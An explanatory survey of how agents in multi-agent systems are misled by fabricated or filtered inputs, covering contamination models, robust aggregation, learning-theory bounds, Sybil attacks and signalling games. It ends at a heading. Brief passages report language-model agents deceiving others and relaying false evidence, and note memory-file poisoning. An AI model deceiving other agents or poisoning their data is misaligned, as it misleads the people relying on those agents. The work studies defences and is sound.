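# How agents in multi-agent systems are misled by inputs from other agents

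## Fabricated inputs and filtered inputs

In computer science and economics, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a trading program, a delivery robot, a person shopping online or a chatbot that can run searches and send messages. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another. Markets have always been multi-agent systems, but more of their agents are now software. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe groups of AI agents that already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to military commanders, and they expect such groups to spread to energy and transport networks.

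No agent observes everything relevant to its choices, so agents rely on each other's reports. The supplier is the agent that provides an input, and the receiver is the agent that learns from it or acts on it. An agent is often both, because it passes on what it has received.

A supplier can mislead a receiver in two main ways. Fabrication (also called input spoofing) means supplying an input that reports something false. Filtering means choosing which true inputs to supply and which to hide, so that the receiver sees a distorted picture of how often each kind of thing occurs. The receiver would find no errors in a filtered set even if it checked every report.

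How long the damage lasts depends on what the receiver does with the input. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on predictive machine learning by whether they occur during training, when an algorithm fits a model to data, or during deployment, when the finished model handles new cases. A false report of ice affects one decision if a car acts on it at once, but if the report is in the data used to train the car's model, it can distort many later decisions, including some made long after the supplier has gone. The distinction is somewhat less clear for agents built on language models, which can save a report in a memory file and consult it for weeks without being retrained.

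### Manheim's three models

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists five ways interacting agents can fail. Hammond and colleagues name it as the earlier work most similar to their own. Manheim's fourth failure mode, "input spoofing and filtering", occurs when an opponent gives a victim agent filtered evidence or adds fabricated evidence to the data the victim learns from. He divides this failure mode into three small models.

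In input spoofing (model 4.1), the victim receives public data D(xᵢ | t) about the present state of the world. It builds a model from these data and uses the model to choose actions that return rewards f(x | t). The opponent can generate events xᵢ that poison what the victim learns, without changing the rewards. The victim's choices still make sense given its model, but that model is partly based on events the opponent fabricated. Manheim's examples include false reviews on a rating site.

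Active input spoofing (model 4.2) has the same set-up, except that the victim uses active learning, so it chooses what data to collect next, usually where it expects to learn the most. The opponent can then plant sources that look very useful, and the victim's selection rule leads it to them. Manheim mentions honeypots, which are decoys built to attract a visitor, and crowds of fake identities. Attacking this kind of victim takes less effort than attacking one that samples at random, because a few planted sources can make up much of the data it gathers.

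Input filtering (model 4.3) also starts from model 4.1, but the opponent hides true evidence instead of generating false evidence, to systematically alter the distribution of events that the victim sees. In Manheim's example, traders do this by moving transactions they want to hide into private deals or "dark pools", trading venues that keep orders out of public view. Manheim also notes, importantly for defence, that "selective filtering can have similar effects" in some systems where nobody can produce arbitrary false data points. For example, if sensors sign every reading with a secret key, a supplier who cannot forge a signature can still withhold a reading.

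Manheim defines and illustrates these terms, but he doesn't prove anything about how far filtering can go or measure any effect, so other kinds of work would have to test the claim of "similar effects". He also sorts his examples a little loosely. He classes as spoofing both false reviews and discouraging reviews from the customers likely to be least or most satisfied, but the second example fits his filtering model better.

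Filtering and fabrication both change the distribution that the receiver sees, so data can be distorted even if every item is true. A supplier that filters customer reports can hide every report of an event, or inflate the event's share by hiding other reports, but it would have to fabricate to report a battery fire that no customer had. If a supplier only fabricates, it can surround the one true report of a fire with a thousand invented compliments, but a receiver that searches for that report can still find it.

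### Neighbouring cases

Hammond and colleagues use "deception" for any action designed to mislead others, which is broader than either fabricating or filtering inputs. Their definition includes real actions, such as a trader making real purchases to set off a rush. That trader has supplied no false evidence, while a trader who posts orders only to cancel them has. Manheim puts these two cases under different failure modes.

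Tampering in transit is a separate case, in which the supplier sends a true report and a third party alters it in storage or on the way. Manheim classes this as goal co-option, the failure mode in which an opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on. The receiver may end up with the same false number as it would from a lying supplier, but the remedy differs, because a digital signature exposes the alteration but doesn't protect against a supplier who signs a lie. In a chain of agents, one that rewrites a message before passing it on is best counted as the supplier of the new version, and so as a fabricator.

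An input can also be false because of an honest error, as when a sensor drifts or a program misreads a page, and the mistake can then spread to other agents. Hammond and colleagues discuss this as error propagation, while NIST leaves flaws without an adversary out of its taxonomy. Honest error is treated separately mostly for a statistical reason, which is that independent mistakes without a common bias partly cancel in a large sample, while an adversary picks falsehoods that all bias the result in the same direction. However, in experiments on groups of language-model agents, *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that honest agents could keep relaying a deceiver's false evidence after the deceiver had left. Such an input is still a fabrication, even though the agent that delivered it didn't invent it.

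### One hundred reviews

Suppose 100 customers have reviewed a product and 60 of the reviews are positive. The receiver is a shopping agent that ranks products by their share of positive reviews, and the seller wants it to calculate a share of 75%.

If the seller invents *a* positive reviews, the share becomes (60 + *a*) / (100 + *a*), which reaches 0.75 at *a* = 60, or 120 positive reviews out of 160. If the seller hides *h* negative reviews, the share becomes 60 / (100 − *h*), which reaches 0.75 at *h* = 20, or 60 out of 80. A seller who can do both can reach 0.75 by replacing 15 negative reviews with invented positive ones, which keeps the total at 100. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes the same three powers for an attacker who can inject, eliminate or substitute training examples, with a limit on the number of changes.

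The site could now check whether each reviewer is a real customer and discard reviews from anyone who isn't. This example assumes that every invented review comes from an invented reviewer.

| What the seller does | Reviews shown | Positive | False reviews shown | Positive after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 60 (60%) | 0 | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Invents 60 | 160 | 120 (75%) | 60 | 60 of 100 (60%) |
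| Hides 20 | 80 | 60 (75%) | 0 | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Swaps 15 | 100 | 75 (75%) | 15 | 60 of 85 (71%) |

The check undoes the fabrication completely. It leaves the filtering untouched, because all 80 remaining reviewers are real and all of them wrote what they thought. Against the swap it removes the inventions and leaves the gaps. (It would also miss a real customer whom the seller pays to write a false review, so even against fabrication it depends on the assumption above.)

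To detect filtering, the site needs to know how many reviews to expect. If its own count is 100 submissions and the page shows 80, then 20 are missing. The count doesn't help if the seller talked unhappy customers out of writing reviews. Buyers' silence can also be innocent, since many never review anything.

With *n* reviews, a true positive share *p* and a higher target *q*, the seller must invent *n*(*q* − *p*)/(1 − *q*) positive reviews or hide *n*(*q* − *p*)/*q* negative ones. Hiding therefore takes fewer reviews when the target is above one half, and inventing takes fewer when it is below. To reach 90% in the example, the seller must invent 300 reviews or hide 34. To lift a product with 100 reviews from 10% to 25%, the seller must invent 20 or hide 60. The number of reviews is only part of the difficulty, because inventing a review may take no more than a new account, while hiding one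 takes some control over what other people have written.

### What a threat model must state

A threat model is the set of assumptions about the adversary under which a claim of safety or damage holds. When two results seem to contradict each other, they are often based on different assumptions about the adversary.

A threat model must first specify how many suppliers are bad. The usual measure is the corruption fraction, which can mean either the share of inputs or the share of suppliers that the adversary controls. These can differ widely. If one supplier sends 30 reports and 70 others send one each, an adversary who controls the first controls about 1% of the suppliers but 30% of the inputs. Filtering complicates the measure further. None of the 80 visible reviews in the example above is false, so the fraction is meaningful only relative to the 100 that existed. A threat model must also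 specify how freely the bad suppliers can act. The harshest common assumption is that they are Byzantine agents, which may deviate from the agreed procedure in any way, including by telling different agents different things.

What the adversary knows matters as much. NIST separates white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the learning system, from black-box attacks, which assume minimal knowledge or none, with gray-box attacks in between. Researchers make the strong white-box assumption mainly to test systems against the worst case. Adversaries also differ in whether they see the actual data. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) contrasts an oblivious adversary, who can alter the distribution that samples come from but not the individual samples, with an adaptive one, who looks at the samples and then changes particular points. The seller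 who reads all 100 reviews and removes the 20 most damaging is adaptive.

Agreement among agents is weaker evidence when they may have coordinated. Ten agents that fabricate reports independently will probably give ten different accounts, but if they settle on one account beforehand, a receiver that counts votes will treat their agreement as corroboration.

Last, a threat model must specify whether one party can create new identities at will. Sybil identities are many apparent agents that one party controls. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under assumptions he considers unrealistic for large systems. He considers several checks a receiver might try. The receiver can require each identity to solve a computationally demanding puzzle, but a party with ten times the minimum computing power can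 then pass as ten. If the receiver tests newcomers one after another, a single party can reuse the same computer and pass as any number. If accepted identities can vouch for new ones, a large enough group of hostile identities can vouch for any number of counterfeits.

According to Douceur, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities tolerates only a fraction φ/*g* of bad parties when each can present *g* identities. For example, if a system tolerates 30% bad identities and each bad party presents ten, the formula gives a limit of 3% bad parties. The exact figure is nearer 4%, because the fake identities also increase the total. If creating identities takes no resources, *g* has no limit and the system can't guarantee that it will tolerate even one bad party.

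### Input validation and robust aggregation

Input validation means checking an input, or its source, before using it. A receiver can check the input's form (is this temperature physically possible?), the sender's identity, whether the input agrees with the receiver's own observations, and its provenance, the record of where it came from and who passed it on. *When Truth Is Distributed* recommends that designers separate first-hand evidence from repeated relaying and verify that sources are independent, since five agents repeating one witness add no new evidence. All these checks examine inputs that have arrived. Similarly, NIST's definition of data poisoning covers an adversary who inserts or modifies training samples but does not mention one who withholds them. Withholding samples can be enough to mislead a model. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi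 and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks that only removed training examples, to make a model misclassify one chosen item. They removed at most the square root of the dataset's size (100 examples out of 10,000, for instance). When the attacker knew the learning method, the attacks typically worked 80 to 100% of the time and barely changed the model's overall accuracy. Data sanitation, a defence that screens training data for bad examples, has none to remove in such a case.

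Robust aggregation limits the harm from bad inputs that get through by combining many inputs with a rule that a limited number of them cannot move far. If five thermometers read 16, 18, 21, 24 and 27 degrees, their mean is 21.2 and their median, the middle value, is 21. If an adversary replaces the 27 with 1,000, the mean jumps to about 216 and the median stays at 21. The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest fraction of inputs an adversary must corrupt to move the result without limit. That is a single input for the mean and about half the inputs for the median. Filtering can still shift the median. If the adversary instead hides the readings of 16 and 18, the median of the remaining three is 24, though all three are correct and none stands out. The result cannot, however, leave the range of the true readings. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*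 (2016) gives algorithms that work against a "full adversary", who inspects the sample, removes some points and puts arbitrary ones in their place. Such guarantees require a cap on the fraction of inputs the adversary touches, and there is no such cap when the adversary can create identities freely or when omissions go unrecorded.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these attacks and defences comes from several fields with different standards. Proofs establish what any adversary within a stated threat model can or cannot do, but not whether real suppliers fit the assumptions. Game theorists work out what suppliers with given aims would choose to report if they reasoned as the model assumes. Training experiments measure the damage to particular algorithms on particular datasets, under the attacks that researchers thought to try. In simulated markets and games, researchers can vary the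 adversary while holding the rest of an artificial world fixed. Tests with vehicles and robots add real sensors and radio links, usually on a small scale. Experiments on language-model agents show how specific models respond to false or selected evidence, but the results can become outdated quickly as new models replace old ones. Records from markets, review sites and deployed AI agents cover real cases, but only those that somebody detected, and successful filtering is hard to detect.

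## Proofs about one learner whose data are added to, hidden or replaced

The simplest setting for a proof has one receiver, who wants to learn about a distribution P from a sample, and one adversary, who decides which data reach the receiver. Statisticians have studied this kind of interference, which they call contamination, since the 1960s. In this section, ε is the fraction of inputs that are corrupted, except in the last part, where it is the fraction of suppliers.

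### Three models of contamination

In additive contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced, the receiver's data come from the mixture

P′ = (1 − ε)P + εQ,

where the adversary may choose any distribution Q. A share ε of what the receiver sees is therefore the adversary's invention, so this is a model of fabrication.

In subtractive contamination, the data come from P conditioned on an event E that has probability at least 1 − ε:

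P′(A) = P(A | E), with P(E) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here E is the event that the adversary lets an input through, so this is a model of filtering.

Strong contamination allows both. Its adversary, the "full adversary" mentioned earlier, can replace up to ε*n* of the *n* honest samples (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019, *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*).

The seller in the earlier review example used all three kinds of contamination. Inventing 60 reviews is additive contamination with ε = 60/160, or 37.5%. Hiding 20 is subtractive contamination with ε = 20%, and swapping 15 is strong contamination with ε = 15%. The additive ε is a share of the reviews the receiver sees, while the subtractive ε is a share of the reviews that existed before any were hidden.

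Two inequalities follow from the definitions, for any event A:

- under fabrication, P′(A) ≥ (1 − ε)P(A);
- under filtering, P′(A) ≤ P(A)/(1 − ε).

By the second, filtering cannot put weight where P has none, because the right-hand side is zero whenever P(A) is zero. Filtering also can't make a rare event much more frequent. If the adversary may hide a tenth of the inputs, an event with a true frequency of 1% can rise to at most 1.11%. But the adversary can hide that event completely, because it makes up less than a tenth of the inputs. An adversary who instead invents a tenth of the inputs can give a frequency of 10% to something that never happens, but can only dilute the 1% event to 0.9%. Filtering is therefore the greater danger to a receiver watching for rare warnings, while fabrication is the greater danger to one that reacts strongly to any alarm.

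### The mean and the median

Suppose P is the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), ε is 0.1, and the sample is so large that we can ignore sampling error.

If the adversary invents a tenth of the data and places it all at 100, the mean becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. If it instead hides the lowest tenth, which is everything below −1.28, the mean of the rest is the height of the normal curve at −1.28 divided by 0.9, or 0.1755/0.9 ≈ 0.195.

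The median, by contrast, is 0.140 when a tenth of the data is invented and lies far to the right, because 0.5/0.9 = 55.6% of the honest data lie below that point. It stays the same whether the invented points are at 100 or at a million. When the lowest tenth is missing, the median is 0.126, because 10% + 45% = 55% of the original distribution lies below that point.

| What the adversary does | Shift of the mean | Largest shift of the median |
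|---|---|---|
| Invents a tenth, at 100 | 10 | 0.140 |
| Hides the lowest tenth | 0.195 | 0.126 |
| Replaces the lowest tenth with points at 100 | 10.18 | 0.253 |

With the mean, fabrication does about fifty times as much damage as filtering, and the factor has no limit because the adversary can choose a number larger than 100. With the median, the two do nearly equal damage, almost entirely because the median reduces the damage from fabrication. It reduces the damage from filtering only from 0.195 to 0.126. A robust rule therefore prevents most of the damage from fabrication but rather little of the damage from filtering.

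No rule would do better in the worst case. Diakonikolas and Kane give the standard argument for fabrication. Suppose the true distribution is one of two normal distributions, centred at −0.140 and +0.140. An adversary who can fabricate a tenth of the data can add to each distribution the weight that the other has in excess, making the two mixtures identical. The receiver can't tell which distribution is the true one, even with infinite data, so any estimate is off by at least 0.140 in one of the cases. The same argument works for filtering with centres at ±0.126, except that the adversary hides everything outside the overlap of the two curves.

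The breakdown point gives a cruder comparison. A fabricator needs one input to move the mean without limit and about half the inputs to do the same to the median. Against filtering alone, both have a breakdown point of 1, because neither can move without limit as long as some fixed share of the true data gets through. So the near-equality in the table holds only for small ε. At ε = 0.4, fabrication can move the median by 0.967 and filtering can move it by 0.524. At ε = 0.5, fabrication can move it without limit, while filtering can move it by 0.674.

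### A general bound on the mean under filtering

The normal distribution has few extreme values for an adversary to hide. For other distributions, the variance is enough to bound how far hiding data can shift the mean. Let X have mean μ and variance σ², let *a* be the share of the data that the adversary hides (at most ε), and let *d* be the resulting shift in the mean. The visible and hidden data together still average μ, so if the visible data average *d* above μ, the hidden data average *d*(1 − *a*)/*a* below μ.

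Each part contributes to the variance at least its weight times the square of its distance from μ. Therefore

σ² ≥ (1 − *a*)*d*² + *a* · *d*²(1 − *a*)²/*a*² = *d*²(1 − *a*)/*a*,

and rearranging gives |*d*| ≤ σ√(*a*/(1 − *a*)) ≤ σ√(ε/(1 − ε)).

At ε = 0.1 the bound is a third of a standard deviation, compared with 0.195 standard deviations for the normal distribution. The bound is exact when the visible values all equal one number and the hidden values all equal another. For example, if 60 of 100 reviews are positive, σ is √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49. A seller who hides the 40 negative reviews raises the positive share from 60% to 100%, a shift of 0.40, and the bound is also 0.49 × √(0.4/0.6) = 0.40.

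For small ε this is about σ√ε. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, no estimator can guarantee an error of smaller order under strong contamination if the receiver knows only that the variance is bounded. So, up to a constant factor, the plain mean under filtering is as accurate as the best robust rule is when the adversary can both remove and add data. They also show why an assumption like bounded variance is necessary. Suppose each distribution in a family has one special value that occurs with probability ε and equals the mean, while no other value ever repeats. Any value that appears twice in an unaltered sample must then be the mean. An adversary who deletes the repeated value removes all the information the sample held about the mean.

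The median-of-means is a popular rule for data with unknown shape. It splits the sample into blocks at random, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. It works because *m* bad inputs can spoil at most *m* blocks, so the receiver needs more than twice as many blocks as bad inputs. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025) prove in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* that the rule's error has the best possible order for distributions with finite variance, even when up to 40% of the data are bad. But for some distributions with light tails, it is worse than the best rules.

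Their analysis also shows that the error shrinks until the sample reaches about log(2/δ)/ε observations, where δ is the chance of failure that the receiver accepts, and then levels off. With a tenth of the data bad (ε = 0.1) and δ = 5%, that is about 37 observations, although the formula ignores constant factors.

Receivers often estimate many quantities at once, and small errors add up. If the receiver takes the median of each of *d* coordinates separately, the total error can reach the order of ε√*d*. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that in many dimensions a receiver can't just find and remove the bad points, because each may look ordinary on its own while together they move the mean a long way. Algorithms since 2016 have avoided this growth with *d* using a reasonable amount of computation.

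### What choosing the lost examples adds

An adversary with a fixed number of slots in a dataset may have to overwrite true data to insert false data. It then matters who chooses which true data are overwritten.

Learning theorists have separated these cases for classification, in which the learner receives examples labelled by an unknown rule and must predict the labels of new ones. Under malicious noise, the adversary gains control of each example independently with probability η and may replace it with anything. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to replace, at the same average rate.

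Both adversaries fabricate freely. But under malicious noise the lost examples are a random selection, so the surviving ones are still a fair sample, only smaller. Under nasty noise the survivors are a filtered sample. The gap between the two therefore measures what choosing the lost examples adds to fabrication. (It isn't a perfectly clean measure, because the nasty adversary also knows the whole sample when it writes its false examples, while the malicious one knows only the examples so far.)

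Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare the two kinds of noise for algorithms that run in a reasonable time. With unlimited computing time, the two differ little, because an algorithm can search every candidate rule for the one that best fits the data and achieve an error of order η in both models.

Malicious noise and nasty noise are essentially equivalent for learners that must work for any distribution of examples. If an efficient algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then some efficient algorithm tolerates nasty noise at the same rate, with an error larger by about η. Replacing an example amounts to removing a true one and adding a false one. The learner already tolerates the additions. The removals change the distribution of the examples but leave every remaining label correct, so a learner that works for every distribution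 can handle them too. Its error still increases, because the rule it learns is accurate for the examples it saw but may be wrong on those the adversary removed. The best possible error for a deterministic rule is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise, or about 11% and 20% at η = 0.1.

The result reverses for learners designed for one fixed distribution. Blanc and colleagues prove that for any number *r*, however large, there is a learning problem that an efficient algorithm can solve under malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy on the same problem under nasty noise at rate η/*r*. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse).

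In the construction, some examples encode a secret key, with each bit repeated many times, and nobody can predict the labels of the other examples without the key. A malicious adversary can't remove all the examples showing that a bit is 1, but it can add examples showing that the bit is 0. The learner notices the contradiction and treats the bit as unknown, and the encoding has enough redundancy for the learner to recover the key even when many bits are unknown. A nasty adversary can also remove the original examples, so the learner sees a wrong bit and no contradiction. Because the encoded keys contain few 1s, the adversary can turn every 1 into a 0 by changing a small share of the examples, which makes all keys look the same.

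Blanc and colleagues call this problem artificial and identify a natural condition under which the gap nearly closes. An algorithm ignores contradictory examples if its output doesn't change when someone adds the same case twice with opposite labels. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, some efficient algorithm tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. The factor of two arises because an adversary who can only add data needs two additions to replace a true example with a false one. The first repeats the true example with the opposite label, which in effect deletes it, and the second inserts the false example. Blanc and colleagues prove, again assuming that one-way functions exist, that the factor can't be improved in general.

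This suggests that contradictions between reports are worth keeping, because they show the receiver that at least one report is wrong. A rule that lets conflicting reports cancel out discards that information. If someone filtering the reports removes the true one, the receiver no longer sees the contradiction.

### Learning a whole distribution

Filtering does fairly little harm to a receiver that is learning to classify, since the remaining labels are correct. It does more harm to a receiver that has to learn the distribution itself. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (Ben-David, Bie and colleagues, 2024) proves that any class of distributions learnable from clean data remains learnable under additive contamination, up to an error proportional to ε. This does not hold for some classes under subtractive contamination, even with unlimited data and computing time.

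The positive result uses a brute-force method. The learner fits a candidate distribution to every subset of the data of a suitable size and selects the best candidate. At least one of these subsets contains no invented points. The method is far too slow to use, but it shows that the data still contain enough information to learn the distribution.

The proof of the negative result starts with a class of distributions that no algorithm can learn from a finite sample, and adds to each distribution one extra point that encodes which distribution it is. The new class is easy to learn, because the learner only has to wait for the extra point to appear. An adversary who hides that point leaves the learner with the original class, which it can't learn. An adversary who can only add points, and must choose them in advance, can't do this because the extra point still appears.

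*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* settles a question that Ben-David and colleagues had left open, by showing that an adversary who sees the sample before adding points can also defeat the learner. Roughly, the adversary adds the points that a deleting adversary would have removed from a sample of some other distribution, so the learner can't tell which of several distributions the data came from. Deleting points is strictly more powerful than adding them when the adversary can't see the sample, but for these classes the difference disappears when it can.

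The classes in these proofs are contrived, as the 2025 paper says of its own example. The proofs show that some learnable classes can't be protected against filtering, but they don't show that this is true of ordinary classes such as normal distributions.

### How much it helps the adversary to see the sample

A seller who reads every review before deciding which to hide loses most of the advantage over one who applies a fixed rule if the receiver asks for more reviews than it needs and uses a random subset of them. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) proves this for adding, hiding and replacing data. If an algorithm works on *n* inputs against an adversary who commits in advance, then running it on *n* inputs chosen at random from a much larger sample works about equally well against an adversary who sees that larger sample.

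*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that helps explain why using only a random part of the data can protect a learner. An algorithm counts the heads in a series of coin flips and checks whether the count is a multiple of 100. An adversary who sees the flips can control the answer by altering a few of them. If the algorithm uses only a random subset of the flips, the adversary doesn't know which ones will be counted, so it can't choose its changes to produce the answer it wants.

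However, the guarantee requires a sample of the order of *n*⁴(ln *D*)²/*t*⁴, where *t* is the difference in behaviour that the receiver tolerates and *D* is the number of things the adversary can turn one input into. For filtering, *D* is only 2, because the adversary either keeps an input or removes it. Even then, *n* = 100 and *t* = 0.1 give almost 500 billion inputs before constant factors. The true requirement may be much lower, but Blanc and Valiant prove that some polynomial increase is unavoidable, including for filtering.

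In their example, a receiver must estimate how many different values a source produces, out of *m* possible ones, when each value it produces is equally likely. If a fixed rule filters the inputs, about √*m* of them are enough (ignoring logarithmic factors), but if the adversary sees the sample before filtering it, the receiver needs at least about *m*. For a million possible values, that means roughly a thousand inputs in the first case and a million in the second. A receiver normally estimates the number of values from repeats, because many repeats suggest few values. In a small sample there are so few repeats that an adversary who sees them can hide them all. An adversary could use a similar method to make a few reviewers look like many.

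The theorem does not contradict the results on distribution classes that an adversary can spoil by adding points only if it sees the data first. When inputs can take infinitely many values, *D* is infinite for an adversary who adds points, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Choosing between two explanations

The receiver often only has to decide between two explanations of the data, P and Q. Without contamination, the best test multiplies the likelihood ratios P(x)/Q(x) of all the observations. Huber showed in 1965 that under additive contamination, the best test first clips each ratio to keep it between a lower and an upper limit, which restricts how much any single observation can affect the decision.

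Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, extend this to filtering, where the adversary hides data. They work out the worst pair of distributions that the adversary can produce and show that the best test is again a clipped one. They measure hiding by how much it can inflate probabilities, so hiding a tenth of the data corresponds to ε = 1/9. For this task, up to constant factors, a receiver needs as many observations when data are hidden as when data are added, once ε is adjusted slightly, and an adversary who may do both is no worse than one who adds at twice the rate. Letting the adversary see the data first changes little here.

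Vallinayagam and colleagues also show that it can matter a great deal if the receiver doesn't know ε. In some of the cases they construct, a slight increase in ε multiplies the necessary sample size by a polynomial factor. In others, a test designed for a slightly too small ε does about as well as a coin toss, with its two error probabilities adding up to nearly 1, and more data makes this worse. If the overlap between P and Q is at least 1 − ε, a filterer who can hide a share ε of the data can make P and Q look identical, so no test can tell them apart.

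### What knowing the supplier buys

In all these results, the learner doesn't know who supplied each piece of data. Multi-agent systems often do better, because the receiver knows who sent what. From here on, ε is the share of suppliers who are bad.

Suppose the receiver wants to know how often a coin lands heads. Each supplier sends the results of *k* flips, but a tenth of the suppliers invent theirs. If the receiver pools all the flips and sees 50% heads, the true share could be anywhere from 44.4% to 55.6%, no matter how many flips there are. If it instead takes the median of the suppliers' shares of heads, the honest shares cluster tightly around the true one, and the bad tenth can move the median only within that cluster. For a fair coin and a very large number of suppliers, they can move the median from 50% to at most 51% when *k* = 100, and to about 50.07% when *k* = 10,000.

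Qiao and Valiant (2018) prove the general version in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. They assume that at least a share 1 − ε of the suppliers draw batches of *k* inputs from distributions within a distance η of the true one, while the others may send anything, even after seeing the honest batches. The receiver can then learn the distribution with an error of order η + ε/√*k*, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor, even with infinitely many suppliers. For a fixed *k*, the ε/√*k* term remains because bad suppliers can send batches that look like honest batches from a slightly different distribution. When the data are pooled without supplier labels, the corresponding error is of order ε, so with 100 inputs per supplier, knowing which supplier sent each input makes this error about ten times smaller.

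The advantage carries over to classification. The damage from an adversary that controls a fixed share of a single pool of examples never falls to zero. Konstantinov, Frantar, Alistarh and Lampert proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) that the damage can fall to zero if the adversary instead controls a fixed minority of the sources and every source supplies more and more data. The receiver can compare whole datasets and drop those that differ from most of the rest. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019), Konstantinov and Lampert used a small trusted dataset as the reference and gave less weight to sources that deviated from it.

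These comparisons also help against filtering. A supplier who hides its tails sends a batch with too many heads, which stands out beside the others although every flip in it is real. But the comparison fails if most suppliers filter in the same way. If every supplier hides a tenth of its flips, all of them tails, every batch from a fair coin has about 55.6% heads, and the median is also about 55.6%. In Qiao and Valiant's terms, this distortion is part of η, and adding suppliers or flips doesn't reduce it.

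That case is probably common, because suppliers in the same business tend to have the same reasons for hiding the same things. For example, sellers prefer to hide complaints. The proofs assume that only a minority of suppliers are bad, which fits an outside attacker who has taken over a few suppliers better than it fits suppliers with a shared interest.

Real suppliers break other assumptions too. Most of the guarantees need an upper limit on ε, which the receiver can estimate from the data in some cases. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) shows how to do so when labels flip at random, but an adversary has no reason to flip them at random. If one party can create Sybil identities at will, there may be no useful limit. Honest suppliers also differ from each other for good reasons. A car that drives in the mountains reports more ice than the rest of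 a fleet, and a receiver that drops unusual suppliers would drop it first. Most of the proofs also assume that honest inputs are independent, which fails when agents repeat each other's reports.

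## What game theory says about claims that can and cannot be checked

If every seller hides its complaints, comparing sellers won't reveal that complaints are hidden. But a receiver that knows why sellers hide complaints can ask what a seller with fewer complaints would have shown. Game theorists study this kind of reasoning. They assume that the receiver knows the aim of the supplier (the "sender" in this literature), and they set no limit on the share of bad suppliers. They then look for an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone and the receiver's beliefs match how suppliers behave.

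### Cheap talk

In game theory, talk is cheap when a supplier can make any claim without directly reducing its own payoff and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed supplier whose aims differ somewhat from the receiver's. It finds that in equilibrium the supplier in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

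Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to order a quantity equal to the quality, the seller wants the order to be 0.1 larger, and each loses the square of the distance from its preferred order. If the buyer believed exact figures from the seller, the seller would overstate the quality by 0.1. If the buyer then subtracted 0.1, the seller would overstate it by 0.2, and so on. There is therefore no equilibrium in which the buyer can rely on exact figures from the seller.

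Two vague messages do work, with "low" meaning below 0.3 and "high" meaning above it. The buyer orders 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A seller whose quality is exactly 0.3 would like an order of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so either message suits it equally. Sellers with lower quality prefer to say "low", because their only way to exaggerate is to say "high", and that would raise the order too far above what they want.

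If the seller wants only 0.05 more than the buyer, three messages are possible, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. If it wants 0.25 more or above, no message is informative. The buyer's typical error (the root mean square) is 0.29 with no information, 0.18 in the two-message case and 0.13 in the three-message case. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally, under some further assumptions, that communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer, provided that they settle on the most informative equilibrium. They may not, because there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the supplier has no reason to send useful ones. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that equilibria of the interval kind exist, but the theorem itself is correct and they supply a new proof.)

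The buyer in this example ends up with less information but no false beliefs, because it correctly takes "high" to mean a quality between 0.3 and 1. A seller with a quality of 0.95 also loses, since it can't distinguish itself from one with 0.35. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) adds a penalty for lying to the model, and sellers can then convey more information.

### Disclosure that the receiver can check

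In a second group of models, the supplier can hide information but can't lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both show that, under certain conditions, the supplier reveals everything, even if it is a monopolist with a bad product. Both papers use essentially the same argument, which economists call unravelling.

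Grossman's example is a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted the apples. The seller may print the exact number, "at least" some number, or nothing, but may not print anything false. Suppose all numbers are equally likely and buyers at first assume that an unlabelled box holds the average, 50 apples.

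1. Sellers with more than 50 apples label their boxes, because they would otherwise be paid for only 50.
2. An unlabelled box now holds 25 apples on average, so buyers pay for 25. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples therefore start to label theirs.
3. The average for an unlabelled box falls to 12.5, and sellers with 13 to 25 apples start to label.
4. The average keeps falling, to 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, until only the empty boxes have no label.

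Buyers apply the same reasoning to partial statements. They read "at least six apples" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

Milgrom's proof works without the rounds. A seller can always reveal everything, so it never chooses a report that leaves the buyer's estimate lower than full disclosure would. A rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average across all sellers, so if none is too low, none can be too high. In such a market, a law forcing sellers to disclose would therefore add nothing to a law against lying, which answers the policy question Grossman had in mind.

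### What stops the unravelling

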